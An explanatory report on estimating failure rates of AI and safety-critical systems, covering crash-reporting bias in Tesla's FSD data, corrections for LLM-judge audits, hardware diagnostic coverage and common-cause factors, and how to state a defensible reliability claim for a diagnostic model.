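Missing reports make failure statistics less accurate if severe failures are more likely to go unreported. Tesla's cars report crashes over a mobile data link. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office warns that a car sends no data if a crash is severe enough to disable the link, so Tesla's statistics may leave out some of the most serious crashes. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman says he is aware of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it never received data.

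Suppose 100 crashes set off the airbags and 10 of them are fatal. The data link survives in 95 of the 100, but in only 6 of the fatal ones. The company then undercounts airbag crashes by 5% and fatal crashes by 40%. Scaling up every count by 100/95 would still give only 6.3 fatal crashes. Correcting each severity level separately would work better, but it requires a source that doesn't depend on the data link, such as police records. Koopman suggests that Tesla could count deaths from the lawsuits it receives.

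Tesla's data also misses many mild crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), about Tesla's Autopilot, states that the company mostly receives data only from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices. Airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that police record. Tesla cites an NHTSA estimate that 60% of damage-only crashes and 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police.

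Tesla argues that the fairest test of FSD is a comparison with manually driven Teslas, because both groups report over the same link. This removes some of the bias, but the missing reports cancel out only if crashes in the two groups are equally likely to disable the link. NHTSA's review of Autopilot found that when drivers had stopped paying attention, crashes were often severe because neither the car nor the driver reacted, and severe crashes may be more likely to disable the link.

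Definitions can also exclude failures from the data. Tesla counts a crash as involving FSD only if the system was active within five seconds of the impact, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If a driver notices a dangerous manoeuvre, takes over, and crashes eight seconds later, Tesla doesn't count the crash against FSD. NHTSA also doesn't require manufacturers to report how far their cars have driven, so the agency couldn't calculate a failure rate even from a complete list of crashes.

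### From the test to operation

A detection rate measured in a test can be wrong in operation if the conditions differ. Suppose a monitor detects 98% of failures in clear weather and 60% in fog. If 10% of failures in the test happen in fog, the overall detection rate is 94.2%. If half of all failures in operation happen in fog, the rate is 79%, and 21% of failures go undetected instead of 5.8%. An assessor who has measured the detection rate separately for each condition can recalculate the overall rate from each condition's share of failures in operation.

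Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, build a similar correction into their audit method. Each failure found in testing gets a weight:

weight = share of such tasks in operation / share of such tasks in the test

If one kind of task makes up 10% of operation but only 2% of the test, each failure on it gets a weight of five. The developer has to know these shares, and weighting cannot make up for a kind of task that the test left out. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) similarly warns that when auditors generate their own test cases, finding no failures does not show that real users will encounter none.

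### Audits with few human labels

A language model can judge every output while people check only a small sample. The judge's raw count is misleading because it misses some failures and flags some correct outputs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Written for failures, it is:

failure rate = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

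Here s is the share of failures that the judge flags, and f is the share of correct outputs that it flags. Both come from the sample that people have checked. If s is 70%, f is 10%, and the judge flags 12% of all outputs, the failure rate is (0.12 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10), or 3.3%.

For rare failures, the result depends heavily on f. If the judge flagged 10 of 100 correct outputs, the true value of f could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. Even if s is exactly right, the failure rate could then be anything from 0 to 11%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the same correction for a classifier with an f of 3.2%. Whenever the classifier flags less than that, the corrected estimate is set at zero, so the method can't measure very rare events. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 human labels narrow the accuracy estimate to a range of ten percentage points.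 That may be precise enough to compare chatbots, but not to show that silent failures are below 1%.

Reusing s and f for a different model saves labeling but is risky. The difference s − f measures how well the judge separates failures from correct answers, and the smaller it is, the more the formula magnifies any error. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that one judge's difference on biology questions was 0.53 for answers from one model and 0.18 for answers from another. In one comparison, applying the same correction to two models gave high confidence that the less accurate model was the more accurate one. A developer who upgrades an agent therefore needs new human labels to re-estimate s and f.

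A small first audit can show where further checking would be most useful. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), people checked 350 job postings that a model had labelled as remote or not. They found 62 misses and 8 false alarms, so a diagnostic program recommended directing further checks to postings the model had not flagged.

Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, combine auditing with the everyday decision about what to send to a person. Their method has three steps:

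1. A person checks every decision whose confidence is below a threshold.
2. A person also checks a random share of the confident decisions, for instance 5%.
3. The threshold moves up or down to keep the share of errors that nobody checks near a chosen target.

When reviewers spot-check 5% of the AI's confident decisions, they count each error they find as 20, because about 19 similar errors probably went unchecked. This method doesn't depend on how errors arise, so it works even if the AI or its tasks change over time.

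If the auditor corrects every error they see, the share of errors that nobody checks is exactly 1 − d. The average share can differ from the target by at most

(1/η + 1/γ) / number of errors

where γ is the spot-check rate and η controls how fast the threshold moves. With γ at 0.05 and η at 0.1, this is 10 percentage points after 300 errors. After 30 errors it is 100 points, which guarantees nothing. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may be weak when errors are rare. They also assume that auditors never make mistakes. If auditors catch only 70% of the errors they see, a system that sends them 95% of its errors has a d of about 67%.

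None of these estimates covers kinds of failure that have not yet appeared. Li, Hays and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the chance that the next case contains a new kind of failure, and the limit stays valid however often the developer looks at it. In an experiment with records of coding agents, bringing the limit below 10% took an average of 3,045 sessions when every session had a correct label. With a cheaper automatic labeller and random checks, it took 8,943 sessions but only 896 correct labels. The guarantee requires every failure to have some chance of being checked, so it would not hold for a developer who never audits the agent's most confident work.

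## What evidence would justify the multiplication

Engineers who design safety electronics have multiplied failure rates by detection rates for decades. They can often defend the result because they know in advance how their components break. Developers of learned systems lack that knowledge, so they need other evidence.

### Coverage figures for hardware

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronics that perform safety functions, such as a circuit that closes a valve when the pressure gets too high. ISO 26262 adapts it for road vehicles. Both rely on diagnostic coverage, which Schneider Electric's *diagnostic coverage*, a glossary entry, defines as the detected fraction of dangerous failures:

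diagnostic coverage = rate of detected dangerous failures / rate of all dangerous failures

Coverage is the detection rate d, applied to hardware. To claim a coverage figure, a designer starts from a list of faults. In the standard's first edition, IEC (1999) specified which faults each component's tests had to detect to claim 60%, 90% or 99% coverage. The table shows the requirements for a processor's internal memory.

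| Coverage claimed | Faults the tests must detect |
|---|---|
| 60% | Data or address lines stuck at 0 or 1 |
| 90% | Also broken connections and short circuits |
| 99% | Also memory cells that interfere with each other, and missing, wrong or multiple addresses |

The standard also caps the credit for each technique. A parity bit, which reveals whether an odd number of bits has flipped, receives at most 60%. Comparing two copies of the memory can receive up to 99%.

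The designer then weights each component's coverage by how often that component fails. Suppose a controller's memory has 60 dangerous failures per billion hours, its processor 30 and its clock 10, and the tests detect 99%, 90% and 60% of these, respectively. The tests detect 59.4 + 27 + 6 = 92.4 of the 100 failures, a coverage of 92.4%. Because the weights are failure rates, this method avoids the mistake in Popov and Strigini's example, where the assessor weighted each group by its share of all cases.

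Engineers check such figures by fault injection. *Accelerating Transient Fault Injection Campaigns by using Dynamic HDL Slicing* (2020) describes a method that first identifies which single-bit flips would make a simulated chip fail if it had no safety mechanism, and then injects only those. Harmless flips therefore don't affect the result, which is a share of failures, as d requires. Testing every possible fault in a complex automotive chip would be impractical, according to *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026), so engineers have to choose which ones to test.

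Even with this evidence, IEC 61508 limits how much designers can rely on the calculation. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a university course text, compares these limits to "brake pads". The limits depend on the share of a device's failures that are either detected or put it in a safe state. If that share is between 90% and 99%, a complex device can be used without a backup at the second of the standard's four safety levels. At the third level it needs a backup, however low its calculated failure rate.

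Hardware engineers can also test for silent failures on a schedule. Closing a shutdown valve shows whether it has jammed, and operators can test more often if jams are common. A diagnostic model has no equivalent test, because running it on old scans does not show which new scans it will misread.

### The beta factor for common causes

Two valves in the same salty air may corrode together. Engineers allow for this with the beta factor, β, the share of a channel's failures that come from causes affecting both channels. If each channel fails with probability p, then:

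joint failure rate ≈ β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

If each channel has a failure rate of p = 10⁻⁴ and β = 5% of those failures affect both channels, the joint failure rate is about 5 × 10⁻⁶. Multiplying the two channels' failure rates gives 10⁻⁸, which is 500 times too low.

| β | Joint failures per 100 million demands, if p = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|
| 0% (independence) | 1 |
| 0.5% | 51 |
| 5% | 501 |
| 15% | 1,501 |
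| 100% | 10,000 |

Even at a β of 0.5%, common causes account for most joint failures, so making both channels ten times as reliable makes joint failures only about ten times rarer, not a hundred times.

The current edition of the standard includes a method for estimating β (IEC, 2010). According to exida's *The Importance of Considering Common Cause with Redundant Systems*, the method gives a range of 0.5% to 5% for programmable electronics and 1% to 10% for field equipment. Real values can be higher. For *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They recommend values from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers, where an industry handbook had used 5% to 7%. The rates varied widely between installations, and some had no common-cause failures in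 certain types of equipment.

For rare failures, β is roughly the chance that the second channel fails when the first does. That chance was about 62% for the letter-reading networks that Gottschalk and colleagues trained on separate images. A developer who used a β of 5% from electronics for such a pair would greatly underestimate how often both networks fail together.

### Why fault lists do not carry over to learned systems

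The IEC concedes that nobody can list every physical cause of failure in complex hardware, but designers can list the effects. A memory line stuck at 0 looks the same whatever caused it, so a test can check for it. When a neural network misreads a faded stop sign, however, every component may be working correctly. The mistake comes from what the network learned, so a list of hardware faults would not include it.

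*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that engineers can inject faults into a network by randomly changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. This tests whether the system copes with corrupted memory, but not whether it notices wrong answers from an undamaged network.

Another problem is that, while maintenance records show how often a type of valve jams, no handbook lists how often a particular network will misread a sign behind a branch. Retraining could also change that rate. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) adds that engineers can't fully specify what a learned component should do, and have to revalidate the whole system after retraining. According to Lundteigen, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not permit AI. A 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, identifies some ways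 to use AI in safety functions, and work has begun to turn that report into a standard.

Newer standards require developers to provide an argument instead of a fault list. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the function isn't good enough, such as when a camera can't see in glare. Developers have to look for situations that expose such limits and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a safety case. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe the standard as outcome-based, meaning that it sets objectives but lets developers choose how to demonstrate them. ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, also relies on assurance arguments. Under this approach, a developer who claims 90% coverage has to produce evidence for that figure and can't just look up a technique in a table.

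Some developers may prefer to keep the learned component outside the safety argument. Morikawa and Matsubara explain that a sufficiently independent monitor can take over the whole safety requirement, so the learned component no longer counts as safety-related. The monitor then has to catch every dangerous output.

Another proposal is to use three or more redundant learned components. ISO 26262 treats a combination of three or more independent hardware faults as safe, and under this proposal, simultaneous errors by the learned components might qualify too. The components would have to fail independently, which is hard to justify because neural networks often make the same mistakes.

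### What testing can and cannot show

A developer could avoid these problems by testing the complete system, if the required failure rate is modest. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that 4,602 demands without a failure give 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 10⁻³. The test cases must represent real use, and the testers must recognise every failure. A claim of 10⁻⁴ takes about 46,000 demands, and Littlewood and Rushby put the practical limit of such testing at around that level.

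Continuous operation is harder to test. The threshold for the lowest safety level in IEC 61508 is one failure in 100,000 hours. For 99% confidence that software fails less often than that, it has to run for nearly 500,000 hours without a failure, according to *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*. That is about 57 years on one machine, and an update to the software would restart the count.

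Critical aircraft functions have a target failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Littlewood and Rushby show how such a number can be derived. A fleet of 100 aircraft flies about 10 million hours in its lifetime. If there are 100 possible catastrophic failures and none should happen in that time, each can have a rate of at most about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Demonstrating this rate with 99% confidence would take 4.6 billion hours without a failure, or more than 500 years of continuous operation by 1,000 machines.

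In 1993, Butler and Finelli and, separately, Littlewood and Strigini argued that feasible testing cannot establish failure rates this low. Multiplying the rates of two less reliable channels does not avoid this limit if the multiplication itself has to be justified by testing. Suppose that channels A and B each fail on one demand in 10,000, and a developer claims a joint failure rate of 10⁻⁸. The developer has to show that B fails on no more than one in 10,000 of the demands on which A fails. For 95% confidence, this takes about 30,000 failures of A, with B succeeding on every one. A fails once in 10,000 demands, so collecting them takes about 300 million demands, the same number needed to test the two channels together for a joint failure rate of 10⁻⁸.

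The two numbers always match. If A fails with probability p, and B must fail on no more than a fraction q of A's failures, then:

demands needed ≈ (3/q) × (1/p) = 3/(p × q)

The developer wants to claim a joint failure rate of p × q. Waiting for A to fail in normal use and checking whether the other system fails too therefore takes as long as testing the pair directly, which is why Mobileye could not confirm its bound on joint failures with a short test.

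Civil aviation seems to be a counterexample, because its software has a very good record without such tests. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that careful development makes it likely that a program has no critical faults at all. That claim needs different evidence from the claim that a program has faults but fails only once in a billion hours.

Measuring the overlap is practical when the base system fails often. If a diagnostic model misreads 1% of scans, showing that clinicians correct 99% of its errors takes about 30,000 checked scans, provided the clinicians work under normal conditions and correct every error in the sample. Showing a 99% detection rate takes the same number of scans. Measuring the overlap is the most direct approach for many medical systems and LLM agents.

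### Assuming the worst

If nobody can measure the overlap, a developer can still use a bound that holds for any amount of it:

joint failure rate ≤ the smaller of pA and pB

The probability that both channels fail together is at most the smaller of their individual failure probabilities, because every joint failure is also a failure of each channel. If each channel fails with probability 10⁻⁴, the pair fails with probability at most 10⁻⁴, so the bound justifies no credit for the second channel. It justifies some credit when the second channel is more reliable than the first. For example, if the base system fails in 1% of cases and the other channel in 0.1%, they fail together in at most 0.1%.

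Multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if both channels act on every case and either can prevent the harm alone. A clinician who sees only the scans a model flags cannot correct its errors on the others. Without evidence of how often the model flags its own errors, the safe upper bound on the combined error rate is therefore the model's own error rate.

A failure rate can also be wrong because the evidence for it is weak. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that a component's failure probability is below 10⁻⁵, and decides that 10⁻³ is therefore a safe figure to use. Bishop and colleagues tested this reasoning by considering the worst distribution of beliefs that fits the assessor's statement. If the claimed limit is y and the doubt about it is x, then:

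probability of failure ≤ x + y − xy

With x = 0.01 and y = 10⁻⁵, this is about 0.01, ten times the supposedly safe figure of 10⁻³. The 1% doubt dominates because, in the worst case, a component that exceeds the limit fails every time. To justify 10⁻³ this way, the assessor would need about 99.9% confidence in the original claim. This standard is harsh, but extensive operation without failures can relax it.

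The safety case for Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor shows that weakening a claim can be practical. Experts could not agree that the evidence for its main protection software supported a failure probability of 10⁻⁴. A review of the whole plant found that 10⁻³ would be enough, partly because a simpler backup system could support a stronger claim. After the reactor was licensed, extensive testing supported 10⁻³ with high confidence.

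### A monitor that may be perfect

The backup at Sizewell B is hard-wired and far simpler than the main system, which has about 100,000 lines of code. Such designs led Littlewood and Rushby to a case in which multiplication is valid even if some demands are harder than others. Channel A is complex and sometimes fails. Channel B is simple enough that it may have no dangerous faults at all. Their calculation uses two probabilities:

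- pA is the chance that A fails on a random demand.
- pB is the chance that B is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one possible demand.

The proof has four steps:

1. The system fails only if A and B both fail on the same demand.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect. The chance of a system failure is therefore no greater than the chance that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. B's imperfection does not vary between demands. If A fails, the demand is probably hard, but this does not make it any more likely that B contains a fault.
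4. The chance that A fails and B is imperfect is therefore pA × pB.

Step 3 would not work if B's failure rate replaced pB, because B is more likely to fail on a hard demand. Using pB makes the result cautious, since it treats an imperfect B as failing whenever A does.

If one in 100 monitors built by a certain process has a dangerous fault, pB for a new one is 1%. Evidence for a low pB can include a simple design, a machine-checked proof and tests without failures. A failure in the final tests shows that the monitor is imperfect, and the developer has to replace it. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, but acknowledge that nobody has experience in estimating them.

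The developers could also have misunderstood what both channels need to do. Littlewood and Rushby add a term, C, for this and other common causes:

probability of system failure ≤ C + pA × pB

With C = 10⁻⁵, pA = 10⁻³ and pB = 10⁻², the result is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving pA and pB to 10⁻⁴ each would lower their product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be just above 10⁻⁵. British nuclear guidance recommends not claiming a probability below 10⁻⁵ for common-cause faults, so the whole claim should not go below that either.

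A monitor that works exactly as specified can still do harm if its designers chose the wrong thing to monitor. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, one such monitor treated a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as faulty data and reset part of the electronics. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, and the reset blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover.

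In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks still held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored for low fuel, but the warning computer ignored it unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier and probably without false alarms.

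Another objection concerns what triggers channel B. At Sizewell B, either system can shut down the reactor without knowing whether the other has failed. If B takes over only when A fails dangerously, the design also needs a perfect detector of A's dangerous failures, as *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* points out. Suppose A fails on one demand in 1,000 and the detector misses 10% of those failures. Even if B is perfect, the system then fails with probability 10⁻⁴, which is five times the total in the example above.

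Simple monitors can check only some properties of learned systems. The conventional program in Perception Simplex provably detects stationary obstacles of a certain size, so a claim of possible perfection is plausible for that task. No simple program can confirm that a scan shows no tumour, so a reliability claim about a diagnostic model needs measured rates.

### Putting the detection rate into an assurance case

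Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, show how to include a measured detection rate in a safety case. In their invented example, a car in Germany must recognise stop signs. They set a target that the software miss a stop sign without a warning in at most 0.2% of cases, and they require 99.99% confidence in each statistical estimate.

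Testers run the software on 100,000 images of stop signs. If it missed exactly 200, its measured failure rate would be 0.2%, but its true rate could be higher. To be 99.99% confident that the true rate meets the 0.2% target, they need to see fewer than 149 misses.

They then add a detector for the software's mistakes. It detects 85 of about 200 image failures, or 42.5%. With a sample this small, the true rate could be much lower, so they use the lower limit at 99.99% confidence, about 30%. The test measures the detection rate d on the software's own failures, as the reliability formula requires.

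The car may also leave the conditions covered by the tests, for example by crossing into France. Nobody can test every situation outside those conditions, so Kläs and colleagues assume the software always fails there. The next table shows how each piece of evidence changes the highest failure rate they can accept from the test, after allowing for chance.

| Evidence included so far | Highest acceptable failure rate |
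|---|---|
| Test results only | 0.20% |
| 0.05% of use is outside the tested conditions | 0.15% |
| The detector notices at least 30% of failures | 0.21% |
| GPS detects 99% of drives outside Germany, which make up half of the use outside the tested conditions | 0.25% |
| 0.1% of the test labels are wrong | 0.15% |

The label errors cancel the whole benefit of the detector and GPS. Kläs and colleagues assume that every wrong label hides a real failure, because images that are hard to label are often hard for the software too.

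They recommend detectors of unfamiliar inputs but leave them out of the calculation. GPS can show that a car has left Germany, but nobody has a representative sample of all the unfamiliar situations a car might encounter, so nobody can measure what share of them a detector would flag.

The calculation combines two statistical limits, one for the failure rate and one for the detection rate, and each has a 0.01% chance of being wrong. The combined result therefore has a guaranteed confidence of 99.98%, slightly less than the stated 99.99%. More importantly, the calculation assumes that the car responds safely to every warning, so a complete claim also needs the fallback's success rate on detected failures.

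### A headline claim rewritten

Suppose a company says its diagnostic model misreads 1% of chest X-rays and that clinicians correct 99% of errors, so one patient in 10,000 gets a wrong result. To check this, four hospitals run the complete system on 40,000 scans. Clinicians read the flagged scans during their normal work, and a panel of experts later reads every scan without seeing the earlier answers. The results in the table are invented.

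| Measurement | Count | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans the model misreads (p) | 400 of 40,000 | 1.0% | 0.9–1.1% |
| Model errors the system flags in time (d) | 340 of 400 | 85% | 81–88% |
| Flagged errors that clinicians correct | 306 of 340 | 90% | 86–93% |
| Correct answers the system flags | 1,980 of 39,600 | 5.0% | 4.8–5.2% |
| Flagged correct answers that clinicians change to wrong ones | 20 of 1,980 | 1.0% | 0.6–1.6% |
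| Wrong final results | 114 of 40,000 | 0.285% | 0.24–0.34% |

The 114 wrong results consist of 60 errors that nobody flagged, 34 that clinicians saw but did not correct, and 20 that clinicians introduced. The failure rate is more than 28 times the company's figure.

Because one trial measured everything, the hospitals can count the wrong results directly and don't need to multiply. If separate trials had produced the same intervals, a cautious assessor would take the unfavourable end of each one and follow Littlewood and Povyakalo's rule, quoted by Littlewood and Rushby, to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". This would give a failure rate of at most 0.42%. Each of the five limits has a 2.5% chance of being too favourable, so the assessor could claim only 87.5% confidence in the result.

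A defensible version of the company's claim would be:

> We estimate that 0.285% of final results are wrong (95% interval 0.24–0.34%) for adult chest X-rays at the four hospitals tested, with the tested version of the model and at most 60 referrals per clinician per day. The model alone misreads 1.0% of scans (0.9–1.1%). The system flags 85% of those errors in time (81–88%), and clinicians correct 90% of the flagged errors (86–93%). These figures exclude errors that the expert panel also missed.

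The claim also needs conditions for revising it. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend listing "defeaters", which are specific reasons why a claim might be false, and updating the safety case as developers address them. Rushby, in *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems*, proposes monitoring a safety case's assumptions while the system is running. In this example, the hospitals would stop relying on the figures and measure them again if any of the following happened:

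- The company retrains the model or changes the threshold for flagging scans.
- A hospital introduces a new type of scanner or starts examining a different group of patients.
- Clinicians receive more than 60 referrals a day.
- A quarterly audit of 3,000 unflagged scans finds ten or more errors. The trial results predict about five, and an unchanged system would reach ten in only about one audit in 40.
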